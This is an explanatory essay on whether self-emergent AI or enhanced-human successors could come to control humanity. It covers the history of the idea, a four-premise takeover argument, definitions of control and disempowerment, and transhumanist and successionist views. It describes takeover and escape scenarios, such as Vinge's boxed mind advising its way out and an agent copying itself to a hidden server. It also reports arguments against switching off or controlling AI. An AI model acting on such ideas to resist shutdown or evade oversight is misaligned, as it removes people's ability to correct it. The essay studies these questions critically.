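# Whether self-emergent artificial successors could come to control humanity

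## The question and its history

Since the mid-nineteenth century, novelists, scientists and philosophers have asked whether humanity could produce minds more capable than its own, and whether such minds would then decide what happens to humanity. The question now mainly concerns artificial intelligence (AI) that helps to build better AI, and technology that changes the human body and brain. On some accounts, either could lead to minds that surpass people in science, planning and persuasion by as wide a margin as people surpass other animals. People might still control their own future after that, or something else might.

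An artificial successor is a made or technologically altered mind, or a population of such minds, that could replace humanity as the most capable decision-maker on Earth. A successor could leave humans alive and comfortable but without influence. A single machine would count as a successor, and so would a caste of enhanced people or an economy of companies run by software. Humanity controls its future as long as it can set attainable goals on important matters and reliably achieve them.

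A self-emergent successor arises from a process of improvement or enhancement, without anyone having designed it to rule. People may start the process, pay for it and profit from every stage. For example, a company might build a system to speed up its own research and find years later that no person could understand or overrule the systems descended from it. A machine that a government built in order to hand it sovereignty would be an artificial successor, but not a self-emergent one.

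### Where successors might come from

Most of the current discussion concerns AI that improves AI, and following it requires some knowledge of how developers make AI systems. The leading systems are neural networks, mathematical functions whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers have the network predict the next fragment of each passage in an enormous quantity of text, while an automatic procedure shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After enough repetitions the network can continue almost any text plausibly, which takes a good deal of knowledge about the world. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, developers have the network attempt tasks, score the attempts by human judgement or an automatic check, such as whether a program runs, and adjust the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes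 more common. Developers choose the data and the scores, but the procedure finds the weights, and nobody can simply read off from them what the network will do in a new situation.

An AI agent is a trained model that runs in a loop with tools. A person gives it a goal, such as fixing a bug in a program. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and returns the result, and the model uses the result to write the next command. This repeats until the model reaches the goal or exhausts its budget. AI research consists largely of writing code, running experiments and interpreting the output, so agents can already do parts of it, including work on the next model. Recursive self-improvement would extend this to a full loop in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same, with little or no human work.

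A successor could instead come from humans altered by technology, in which case it would begin with human motives. Drugs, genetic changes, implants or a software copy of a particular brain might each raise ability. Each step could be a medical treatment or a free choice by the person concerned, so a new ruling species could emerge without anyone intending it.

A successor might also emerge from competition among machines, if the systems that spread fastest become the most common regardless of what their makers intended. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) describes an economic version. It supposes that engineers can already make AI pursue the goals they give it, and that lightly regulated firms use this AI to compete. Firms grow from what they retain after wages, returns to investors, depreciation and taxes, so competition favours those whose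 software pushes payments to human workers and owners towards the minimum. No programmer chooses this result, and Pueyo concluded that the rich would be no safer than anyone else. The scenario assumes away nearly all political limits on markets and nearly all technical limits on machines, so it describes a mechanism but does not estimate how likely the outcome is.

### From Butler to Vinge

The earliest detailed version of the idea, Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines*, was about human dependence on machines. It was a letter published in a Christchurch, New Zealand, newspaper in June 1863. Butler, a young English author who had recently read Darwin, asked what creature would follow man as the dominant one on Earth and answered that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He described a variant of natural selection in which people keep and improve the machines that serve them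 best, so machines develop through usefulness to humans as animals do through survival, but much faster. In his account, machines gain more and more power to regulate themselves while more and more people spend their lives tending them.

Butler's argument in the letter does not require machines to want anything. He expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and to live rather well, because machines would still need humans to repair and build them. That protection would last only until machines could reproduce unaided, and he noted that people had an interest in making this possible. His remedy was to destroy every machine immediately. He added that if readers found this impossible, their servitude had already begun. The letter is partly a joke (a footnote discusses the vestigial organs of tobacco pipes), but it contains a recognisable argument that people could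 lose control without a revolt.

Butler built on the letter in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, and later described the letter as the first part of the book he wrote. Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, a history of ideas about evolving machines, explain that he had by then solved the problem of reproduction by treating it as collective. Other machines help to make nearly every machine, much as bees help flowers to reproduce. Butler had also grown gloomier. He now portrayed machines as parasites on the human taste for material comfort, and feared that bodies relieved of all effort would degenerate.

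*R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (Čapek, 1923), the English version of a Czech play of 1920, shows dependence on artificial workers leading to war. A factory makes the workers from a synthetic living substance and leaves out everything that does not serve work, on the principle that the best worker is the cheapest. When workmen in America revolt against these "robots", people arm the robots to suppress the revolt, and governments then place orders for robot soldiers. Human births stop. Universities petition for limits on production, but the shareholders refuse, governments want larger armies and manufacturers keep ordering robots. By the time the robots organise, they outnumber people by at least a thousand to one.

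In the play, Helena Glory, the manager's wife, hopes that more human robots will hate people less, and at her request a scientist alters a few hundred of them. One of these, Radius, declares: "I want to be master over people." The besieged managers later argue about what caused the revolt. The scientist blames his alteration, while a colleague points out that he altered only about one robot in a million and blames the number of robots. Čapek does not settle which explanation is right, but the answer affects the choice of remedy, because changing what machines want would do little to reduce the power they already have from being armed and relied on. The robots win the war but then face extinction because Helena has burned the only instructions for making more.

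In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), the British crystallographer J. D. Bernal expected successors to come out of humanity. He wrote that "normal man is an evolutionary dead end". In his scheme, surgeons would move the brain of an ageing or injured person into a rigid case with an artificial blood supply, mechanical limbs and new senses. They would later connect such brains electrically into compound minds that outlive their members. Bernal gave this scheme or something like it "about an even chance".

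Bernal expected such beings to come to rule largely without force. Scientific bodies would begin as advisers and gain real sovereignty as advances in psychology made advice more powerful and coercion less so. A class of technicians and experts, perhaps a tenth of the world's population, would separate from the rest. The others would leave them alone as long as life was pleasant, and would understand what had happened only when it was too late to act. Unaltered humanity might end up in a "human zoo" so well managed that its inhabitants did not notice. Bernal saw obstacles in science's need to recruit talent from the whole population and in scientists' loyalty to the rest of mankind, but he thought both would weaken with time. His only evidence was his reading of where science and politics were heading.

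In fiction of the same years, S. Fowler Wright's *Automata* (1929) and John W. Campbell's *The Last Evolution* (1932) added a mechanism that Butler lacked. Their machines design their own offspring, so change no longer depends on human engineers. Taylor and Dorin found that takeover by intelligent machines was the most prominent theme in the writing they surveyed up to the 1950s, and that most of the writers thought the evolution of ever more intelligent machines was inevitable. They also warn that this writing may have a dystopian bias, since most of the writers were young white men. The long history of this worry is weak evidence that it is correct.

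Alan Turing, a British mathematician and a founder of computer science, applied the idea to computers. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk on a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) considered what would follow if thinking machines were possible. They would accumulate ability because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," he said, citing *Erewhon*. He did not explain how cleverer machines would get hold of factories, armies or offices. *Irony with a Point*, a scholarly article on Turing's attitude to intelligent machines, places the remark in a passage about intellectuals who fear for their jobs, which is a reason not to read it as a plain forecast. Turing was also cautious about dates. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic*, he called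 the prospect "remote" but "not astronomically remote", and expected it within the next millennium if it came at all.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, named four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers, large networks together with their users, intimate links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He reasoned that once such minds drive progress, they will create still greater minds on a shorter time scale. The statistician I. J. Good had named this runaway process the "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s, and had hoped that the first superhuman machine would be docile enough to explain how to control it. Vinge replied that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more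 than humans are the tools of rabbits.

Much of the paper's influence comes from its argument that prevention would fail. Vinge argued that a ban would not work because every advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that outlawing it only ensures someone else gets it first. Against the proposal to confine the machine, he offered the thought experiment of a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely devise some helpful advice that happened to lead to freedom. He argued that rules built into the machine's mind would also fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than an unrestricted rival.

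These are arguments from incentives and analogy, and Vinge tested none of them. In the jailer story, he assumes that the prisoner thinks far faster than its jailers, and in the argument against bans, he assumes that rivals cannot reach or enforce an agreement. He acknowledged that he might be wrong about the technology. If single neurons compute far more than most experts believed, the hardware of 1993 might fall short of the brain by a factor of as much as ten billion, and progress might level off before anything "woke up". Past forecasts also give reason for caution. Good had thought an ultraintelligent machine more probable than not within the twentieth century, and Vinge repeated a critic's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years.

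### The argument in four premises

With the period detail removed, these writers were defending or assuming parts of a single argument:

1. Successors far more able than humans can arise.
2. They would seek control, or people would hand it to them.
3. Their ability would suffice to get control and keep it.
4. Neither constraint nor alignment would prevent this.

If all four hold, self-emergent successors come to control humanity's future. Constraint means limiting which AI systems people build, how capable those systems become, or what they may do. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what people intend or value.

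Those who deny premise 1 hold that no route leads to minds far beyond the human level, or none soon enough to need planning for. Vinge mentions the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose as critics of machine minds. But Searle's objection is about whether a computer can understand anything, and a machine without understanding in his sense might still outperform people at science or strategy. An objection to premise 1 therefore has to address performance.

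Premise 2 is harder to deny than it may seem, because it covers two ways machines could come to rule. Radius seeks power, while Butler's machines gain it without wanting it, because people find them useful. A sceptic who shows that AI systems have no ambitions of their own has ruled out only the first, and still has to show that governments, firms and voters would keep humans in charge of the important decisions.

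Someone who rejects premise 3 holds that intelligence alone is not enough to gain control, which also takes resources, physical access, time and the cooperation of others. A very clever mind might lack any of these. It would also have to keep control after gaining it, which Čapek's robots fail to do.

A person can accept the first three premises and reject premise 4, and anyone who works on AI safety hoping to succeed must reject it. Premise 4 is false if one safeguard is sufficient, or if several partial ones suffice together. The premises do not settle whether the outcome would be bad, so someone who would welcome successors, as the roboticist Hans Moravec did, can accept all four.

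How strong the premises need to be depends on the verb in the conclusion. To say that successors *could* come to control humanity is to claim a possibility, and for that it is enough that some coherent course of events makes all four true together. To say that they *will* is to claim that the whole conjunction is likely. Its probability is a product in which each factor takes the earlier premises as given:

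P(all four) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3)

For illustration only, putting each factor at 80 per cent gives about 41 per cent for the conclusion, and putting each at 50 per cent gives about 6 per cent. Confidence that successors "will" take control therefore requires every premise to be likely. An estimate of 6 per cent would still support the claim that they "could", and many people would think it high enough to act on.

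Multiplying the factors can also mislead. Each premise covers several routes, so refuting one, such as the kind of brain surgery Bernal described, may barely lower the factor for that premise. The factors also depend on one another. A successor far more able than humans could take control and evade safeguards more easily, so evidence about how far ability can rise is relevant to premises 3 and 4 as well as premise 1.

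## What it would mean to control humanity

Čapek's robots take over the world by killing people, while the inhabitants of Bernal's human zoo live pleasantly and never learn that anyone manages them. A definition of control should explain what people lose in both cases. It should also explain why everyday reliance on machines, such as a city's electricity grid, is not already a loss of control.

### Setting goals and reaching them

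In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even people who write at length about losing control to AI rarely say what control is. They use the definition already given, setting attainable goals and reliably achieving them, but add that the goals need only be plausibly attainable and must not be a foregone conclusion. A goal is a state of the world that someone wants, or a range of such states. Under this definition, being unable to travel faster than light is not a lack of control, because that goal is unattainable. A lottery winner did not control the draw, because buying a ticket is not a reliable way to win. Humanity does not control the sunrise either, because the sun will rise whatever people do.

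Chin and colleagues set no general threshold for "plausibly" or "reliably" and leave both to the context. For example, a trip to the Moon was not an attainable goal for most of history, but it was by the middle of the twentieth century. This flexibility lets the definition cover people, companies and states, but it also means that two careful people could disagree about whether anyone is in control in a given situation.

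Control has four requirements on this account, and one of the paper's examples, a delivery company, illustrates them all. The company must be able to set goals and change them. Its goal is to deliver parcels on time and at a profit, but when bad weather closes a road, it has to find another route, postpone the delivery or cancel it. If it kept sending trucks towards the closed road, it would still have a goal but little control over whether the parcels arrived.

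The company also needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. It has to find out where its parcels are and which roads are open, choose what to do, send out the trucks, then check the results and start again. A fault at any stage can ruin the whole loop. If the tracking data are false, for example, parcels will go to the wrong places even if the managers are sensible and the drivers are willing.

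A perfect loop does not help a company that has too few trucks. Chin and colleagues take this requirement, sufficient capacity, from the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. His law of requisite variety (1956) holds that a system can reach its goals only if it has enough responses to counteract the disturbances it meets. The responses also have to be quick and strong enough, and the system has to use them, so spare trucks that the managers never send out do not count.

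Finally, the people and machines that do the work need goals that fit the company's. A driver may be indifferent to the company's plans to expand and spend every evening learning the guitar, as long as they deliver the right parcels at each stop. The company achieves this through rules and bonuses, without steering the truck from head office. But tighter rules give the driver less discretion, and so fewer ways to deal with the unexpected.

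People can control some things and not others, so it helps to define control relative to a goal. Chin and colleagues use a function f(g, s), where g is a goal and s is a system, meaning the tools, people and institutions someone uses to pursue the goal. The function gives "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system can reliably achieve it, and "no" otherwise. Someone controls goal g if at least one system available to them gives f(g, s) = yes. A shepherd with a good dog can control where the flock goes without controlling where each sheep walks. Nobody has absolute control, because any plan can fail, any control loop can break down, any capacity can run out, and delegating work always gives some power away.

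The city's residents depend completely on the electricity grid, but they can decide what they want from it, notice when it fails, and have engineers repair or replace it. This distinguishes them from the people in Bernal's human zoo, who can do none of these things with their keepers.

### Losing an AI system and losing the future

Most definitions of "loss of control" in AI safety describe situations in which people can no longer oversee or restrain an AI system. Humanity's control of its future is a separate matter of whether people can still get what they need and want, such as a reliable supply of food. Chin and colleagues observe that writers often imply that losing control of an AI system leads to humanity losing control of its future, without explaining how.

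People can lose control of an AI system without losing control of much else. When Air Canada's chatbot promised a discount that company policy did not allow, the airline had lost control of what the chatbot said, but it could still operate its aircraft. An AI agent that copied itself to a rented server where nobody could trace it would be a more serious failure, but if it did nothing further, harvests, elections and hospitals would carry on as before.

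The reverse can also happen. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts swamped with fake AI-generated evidence. Every system producing the forgeries might do exactly what its user asked, so no machine would have escaped anyone's control. But if judges could not examine the evidence fast enough, the public could no longer rely on the courts to decide cases correctly. AI far below the human level could cause this kind of loss.

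This distinction affects premises 3 and 4. Evidence that an AI system could escape its developers does not show premise 3, that it could get control of humanity's future and keep it. A technique that made every AI system obey its owner would not by itself refute premise 4, because millions of obedient systems with competing owners could still leave people unable to achieve what they collectively want. People could also keep control of what they care about without directing every AI system, as the delivery company gets its parcels delivered without directing every turn of the wheel.

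### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes power *over* people, the ability to get them to do things they would not otherwise do, from power *to* act, the capacity to do a broad range of things. One person can gain power to act without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich while everyone else becomes healthier. AI systems could therefore become far more capable without people becoming less so, and anyone who expects human disempowerment has to explain why more capable AI would lead to it. Bales also distinguishes three forms of disempowerment.

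Domination is illegitimate power over people. Some power over people is legitimate and does them no harm. A basketball coach, for example, decides how the players train and who plays where, but the players have agreed to this and benefit from it. Bales mostly leaves open what makes power illegitimate, though he suggests that it depends partly on whether the powerful party could ignore people's interests or act against them. On that view, AI systems could dominate people just by having this power, even if they never gave an order, but Bales concentrates on cases in which they would use it.

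Incapacitation is the loss of people's ability to build good everyday lives, with food, shelter, friendships and something worth doing. AI systems could cause it without controlling anyone's behaviour. If they took most of the land and energy for their own purposes, people might still be free to do as they liked but have almost no resources to do it.

Disenfranchisement is the loss of human influence over how civilisation develops. It need not make daily life worse. Bales imagines that humans keep most of Earth's resources and run a flourishing society there, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way in which humans have no say. People in this scenario can achieve nearly every goal that anyone has today. Whether they have lost control of humanity's future depends on whether such control must include influence over the fate of the galaxy. Bales leaves it somewhat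 open whether the case counts as disempowerment.

Incapacitation and disenfranchisement fit easily into the definition of control as setting and achieving goals. Incapacitation keeps individuals from reaching their personal goals, and disenfranchisement keeps humanity from reaching its collective ones. Domination fits less well, because a person may achieve every goal they set while someone else has the power to stop them at any moment.

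### Five hard cases

Suppose that an AI guardian keeps the peace, cures diseases and consults people about everything except its own position, from which nobody can remove it. People can set most goals and reach them more reliably than anyone does now, but they cannot choose to have a different guardian, or none. This makes their control over all their other goals less secure, because they could not correct the guardian if it changed its mind or misjudged what they wanted. They have therefore lost control of at least one very important matter, although they are not incapacitated and still have some influence over the direction of civilisation.

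An adviser whom everyone always obeys is harder to classify, because people could refuse its advice but never do. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online essay, argues that handing decisions to an aligned AI could increase people's effective control. This is true if people choose the goals and the adviser finds better ways to reach them. But if people also get their information from the adviser, including about how well its past advice worked, they have no independent way to discover a mistake. Chin and colleagues add that people's ability to make decisions may wither after long reliance on AI. The adviser might also influence what people want. Bales does not count the shaping of human beliefs and preferences as disenfranchisement, but he says it raises similar issues. A practical test is whether people would notice if the advice became bad, and could manage without it if they did.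 Bernal's scientific advisers, who gradually became sovereign, would have failed this test.

An economy run by competing AIs may have no ruler. Each system might have a modest goal, such as winning contracts for one company, while their combined activity determines what gets built and who can afford to live where. Bales notes that many such systems could together disenfranchise people without any of them aiming to. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state in small steps, without an abrupt takeover. If no vote, law or purchase could change the economy's direction, humanity would clearly have lost control of it, but it is less clear that the AIs would have gained control. Chin and colleagues allow a loose collective to count as setting goals. Their example is mathematics, a field that nobody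 runs but whose behaviour suggests that it pursues mathematical truth. They admit that attributing goals in this way is rather subjective. An AI economy could fairly be said to be in control if it changed its aims when circumstances changed and overcame attempts to divert it, but not if it merely drifted.

Whether humanity has lost control under a human dictator served by obedient AI depends on who counts as "humanity". By Bales's definition humanity is not disenfranchised, because a human still decides how civilisation develops, yet almost every living person has lost control. For this reason Chin and colleagues insist on stating who is in control and of what. The dictator's rule is not a takeover by artificial successors, because the AI is only an instrument. It would become one if the dictator came to depend on systems that no human could check or replace. The dictator would then be in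 the same position as everyone who obeys the adviser.

A severe enough disruption could leave nobody in control. AI systems might flood courts, markets and news media with material that people cannot check, or shut down infrastructure by mistake, yet be unable to direct what happens next. Chin and colleagues argue on these grounds that humans can lose control without AI gaining it. Such a future could be as bad as a takeover, and severe incapacitation would be likely. But successors would not control humanity, because that would require them to be able to set goals and achieve them.

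### Whether human control is valuable in itself

One reason to value control is that it gets people other things they want, including the chance to correct mistakes. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* challenges this reason, arguing that humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so if an aligned AI were better on every count, refusing to hand over decisions could be a "grave mistake". The argument is sound if the AI is aligned and stays so. People would need a way to discover that it wasn't and to respond, which is a reason to keep the power to take back the decisions they delegate.

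Another reason is that being under someone else's power may be bad even if they treat you well. The political philosopher Philip Pettit holds that a person is free only if nobody can interfere in their choices at will. A horse whose rider lets it wander where it likes is still not free, because the rider can pull on the reins at any time. The philosopher Robert Sparrow applies this to superintelligence, a mind that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every intellectual field. He argues that even a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, who would have the status of well-kept pets. On this view, the guardian that people cannot dismiss would be a bad outcome even if it never made an error.

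Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies to Sparrow that an all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good God could also interfere in anyone's choices, could not be overthrown, and could never be anyone's equal. If these facts are enough to make a friendly superintelligence undesirable, they make God undesirable too. Anyone who would like there to be a God must therefore reject some step in Sparrow's reasoning. In *Super-AI*, a Charles Sturt University news item about the paper, Luck concludes that the loss of freedom would not itself make the outcome bad if "the right kind of agent" caused it, meaning one that gives people as much freedom as possible while keeping the ability to interfere for the right reasons.

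The reply will not persuade someone who is content to say that such a God would be a tyrant, but it does help separate two worries about the guardian. The God in the comparison is good by definition, whereas engineers would have to make the AI good and could fail. A trustworthy enough guardian would satisfy people who fear only that failure. Others would object even if nothing could go wrong, because they value self-government for its own sake, and Luck's argument is a serious challenge only to them. Both groups can accept that successors might have worth of their own, which some people give as a separate reason for welcoming replacement.

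Control also raises a moral question about the minds being controlled. In a 2022 exchange that Chin and colleagues mention, the philosopher Sven Nyholm argued that control is not always good. Self-control is usually admirable, but controlling another person is usually wrong, with slavery as the extreme case. If an AI system were a person, complete control over it might be wrong as well. Nyholm doubts that robots will become persons, but he thinks that even wanting complete control over a robot made to resemble one is troubling because of what it represents. Yet leaving such a machine uncontrolled might be dangerous, which creates a dilemma.

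Vacek replied in 2023 that nobody needs complete control. Employers, teachers and parents already have considerable control over other people, which few find objectionable, and their roles limit what they may demand. An employer may check an employee's work but should not interfere with the employee's religion. Limited but considerable control over AI might be acceptable on the same terms. The comparison weakens Nyholm's dilemma without removing it. An employee can resign and a child grows up, but an AI system might have no way to leave and no prospect of independence. If such systems had interests of their own, designers would have to justify that difference.

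Neither philosopher's argument counts directly against humanity's control of its own future. People can govern themselves without owning or commanding every other mind, as neighbouring countries govern themselves without ruling each other. The arguments conflict with human self-government only if the new minds are so capable that people could not govern themselves without keeping those minds permanently subordinate.

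### Whether humanity ever had control

Some critics think the whole discussion is mistaken because humanity has never had control to lose. No world government sets goals for the species, and few people would say that they chose the present state of the world. Chin and colleagues discuss a theoretical version of this objection by Watson and Brezovec (2025), who argue that societies and political systems develop according to their own internal logic, and that an outsider can disturb them but cannot command them. On this view, control is impossible, and the most anyone can do is observe how a system works and intervene in ways that suit it.

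Chin and colleagues answer that observing a system, shaping its conditions and adjusting to the results is very close to what they mean by control. The delivery company does not command its drivers' every movement either. Chin and colleagues think much of the disagreement is about emphasis, and warn that giving up the word "control" would make it impossible to distinguish people who can steer events from people who cannot.

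This answer works better for companies and states than for humanity. The paper allows humanity to have unstated goals, which an observer infers from people's behavior. A generous enough observer will see any outcome as one of humanity's goals, so humanity will seem to be in control by definition. A stricter standard would be whether people can change course when they dislike the results. Chin and colleagues describe democracy in similar terms, as a capacity for self-correction that fails if elections are too far apart or if voters cannot remove a dangerous leader between elections.

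By this standard the critics are partly right. No single person or institution steers humanity. People have much less control under dictatorships, and people everywhere have less control over problems that need many countries to cooperate. But people can vote out a government, repeal a law, boycott a company or switch off a machine, and they could lose these abilities. Anyone who claims that successors would take control of humanity's future should therefore specify which goals people can reach today and would no longer be able to reach.

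## Transhumanist aims and the case for successors

People could lose control of their future without anyone wanting that, but some people do want artificial successors, including an eminent AI researcher and a co-founder of Google. Their aims matter for premise 2 because successors whom people welcomed would not need to seek control.

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome basic human constraints such as ageing and limited intelligence. Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity as the leading form of mind. The two views share much of their history, but many transhumanists dread replacement by machines, and some want to enhance people partly to prevent it.

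### What transhumanists want

The British biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay with that title. He wrote that the human species could transcend itself as a whole if it wished, and described the result as "man remaining man". He expected this to come more from studying what human nature is capable of, and creating social conditions to suit it, than from machines. Huxley was also a leading figure in British eugenics, the movement to improve the population by influencing who has children, and critics of transhumanism have emphasised this connection.

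The philosopher Max More gave the modern movement its programme in *Transhumanism: Towards a Futurist Philosophy* (1990). His goal was a "posthuman" condition, beyond the biological limits on human life and thought. His circle in California, the Extropians, favoured life extension, self-transformation and free markets. In 1998 More, the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom and others drew up the *Transhumanist Declaration*, in which they looked forward to overcoming ageing, suffering, limited intellect and confinement to Earth. Two of its principles are concern for the well-being of every being that can feel, including artificial minds, and the right of people to use technology on themselves if they wish. Successionists can appeal to the concern for artificial minds, and their opponents to the emphasis on choice.

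Transhumanists usually argue by extending the reasoning behind ordinary medicine. Nearly everyone approves of glasses, vaccines and treatment for dementia, and transhumanists ask why it would be wrong to improve a healthy memory if it is good to restore a failing one. Bostrom described where this might lead in a 2006 essay, *Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*. In a passage that appears in The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning*, he invites readers to imagine their 170th birthday, when they feel stronger than ever and have invented new art forms. The person in this story becomes posthuman and enjoys the benefits, so it gives no reason to want that person replaced by someone better.

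The American inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that people would merge with their machines by the middle of this century. After that, he wrote, "vastly expanded human intelligence (predominantly nonbiological) spreads through the universe". Kurzweil still calls this intelligence human, although hardly any of it would run in human brains. Bakewell, in *Posthumanism, Transhumanism, and What it Actually Means to Be "Human"*, quotes the line and objects, as a humanist, that such visions treat present humanity as "something transitional or wrong" instead of dealing with people as they are. A transhumanist could reply that people who take medicine are not rejecting themselves. This reply fits Bostrom's birthday example better than Kurzweil's forecast, because it is unclear who is being treated in the forecast.

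### Which aims lead to which successors

Some transhumanists want treatments that would give people now alive longer lives and better memories. Such treatments could produce successors if the gains were large and only some people received them, because the treated might come to outclass everyone else. Others want to create posthumans, beings with abilities far beyond those of people today. Living people might become posthumans through implants or through uploading, which means running a detailed copy of a particular brain as software. Those who accept replacement do not require successors to have any bodily or personal link with anyone now alive, so they would accept successors produced by AI that improves AI.

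According to The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that humans would be the first species to design its own descendants. They could either be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or work out how to merge with it. (A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.) Altman has since said that OpenAI wants to build tools to elevate people, not entities to replace them. The Nation asks who would own the computers that ran merged minds, and predicts that billionaires would keep everyone else out. It has no evidence for this prediction, but an uploaded person would depend on the hardware's owner for their existence.

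Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of transhumanism, thinks the difference between merging and replacement matters less than it seems. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, calls both "pro-extinctionism" because biological humans would probably die out either way. A person could want posthumans to live alongside ordinary people, but Torres finds this implausible because posthumans would have no use for biological people, who would go on consuming resources. Yet people pay for nature reserves and for the care of the very old without expecting a return. Posthumans might do the same, depending on what they valued, and Torres's argument assumes that they would value efficiency above nearly everything else.

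### Moravec, Sutton and Faggella

Hans Moravec made the best-known early case for welcoming machine successors in *Mind Children* (1988). He argued that human culture had needed human brains to carry it for most of history, but that machines able to learn and improve themselves could carry it alone. People would live well from the machines' labour for a while and then fade away like aged parents. He thought little need be lost, since the machines could remember almost everything about humanity. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes the conclusion that human genes "have finally outsmarted themselves", which is meant as good news because "the children of our minds" will flourish. The Social Science Research Council's *The AI Apocalypse* likens Moravec's and Kurzweil's hopes to religious stories in which upheaval comes before a new Eden. The likeness may explain some of their appeal,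 but it is not evidence of whether the forecasts are right.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, received the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, in 2025 for his work on reinforcement learning. In an interview that September with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession is inevitable. In his view, no government or organisation speaks for humanity, so there is no consensus about how the world should be run. Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works and go past the human level to superintelligence, and over time the most intelligent things will gain resources and power. He concluded that humanity will therefore give way to AI or to AI-augmented people.

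Sutton also thinks people should be proud of this. He told Patel that the most interesting things in the world have so far been replicators, such as plants, animals and people, which copy themselves without understanding how they work. Parents can produce an intelligent child without knowing what intelligence is. In the coming "age of design", intelligent beings will understand intelligence and so be able to change it deliberately and quickly. Sutton ranks this transition with the formation of stars and planets and the origin of life. In the lecture abstract *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) says people should embrace the change with courage, pride and "a sense of adventure".

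Current AI fits Sutton's account badly, because nobody designs a neural network's weights or fully understands them. In that respect, a network is more like a child than the designed mind he describes. If the age of design is an advance because designers understand what they make, developers could build successors without making that advance.

Some of Sutton's reasons are moral. In a talk summarised in Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports his view that many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control, which could become authoritarian and would stifle cooperation. He also compares AIs to children, and asks what parent would want a button that turns off a misbehaving child. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping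 AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* recounts that the journalist David A. Price included this comparison in a Wall Street Journal essay on people he called "cheerful apocalyptics". According to the excerpt in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, when Price asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton answered that he saw nothing sacred about human DNA.

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market-research firm, is more selective about successors. In *A State-Space of Positive Posthuman Futures*, he describes his podcast series on the "worthy successor" as being about the kinds of posthuman intelligence "that deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences, which the journalist Sigal Samuel attended for Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*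 (2026). Faggella asked the audience to think of consciousness as a flame and of humanity as the torch now carrying it. He suggested that if AI could carry the flame further, and have kinds of bliss and moral value that people cannot imagine, people should let it, and the audience applauded loudly.

Samuel found several positions among the guests. Some were transhumanists who wanted humanity to continue in a greatly altered form. A biologist wanted AI to work out how to merge with people and then take charge of its own evolution, and expected only a select group of humans to make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company said it would be all right if no humans survived, because AI systems learn from human text and so the human spirit would live on. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, as did staff of think tanks that influence US policy, but their attendance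 does not show that they held successionist views. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, came to argue that AI should remain a tool, and Faggella told him that most people in the room disagreed. The Vox account is good evidence that some people inside leading laboratories hold successionist views, but not of how many do.

Effective accelerationism, a movement that the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded in 2022, reaches a similar conclusion from a supposed drive in the universe towards greater intelligence. It holds that people should assist this drive by developing AI as fast as possible, and Verdon has written that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Several investors have praised it on social media, but this does not show that they have seriously considered human extinction and want it. Elon Musk's position is equally unclear. In 2015 he argued against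 the Google co-founder Larry Page, who thought digital minds should be allowed to take over. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took this as support for replacing humanity.

### The argument for succession

Without the cosmic language, the moral case goes roughly like this:

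- The value of a life does not depend on the species of whoever lives it, or on what they are made of.
- Artificial successors could have more of what makes lives valuable than humans can.
- A future that belonged to them would therefore be at least as good as a human one.
- So humans should not prevent it.

None of this requires believing that the universe has a purpose, and many philosophers would accept something close to the opening claim. But the argument does not justify its steps from what successors could be like to what they would be like, or from an outcome being good to people having a duty to let it happen.

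### Species and loyalty

In their 2015 argument, Page accused Musk of "speciesism", which means giving someone's interests more or less weight merely because of their species. If a chimpanzee or an alien can suffer, its suffering matters, and most people would be ashamed to deny it. *Alignment and succession*, an online essay hostile to successionism, grants that the idea draws on the same widening of moral concern that led to women's rights and animal welfare.

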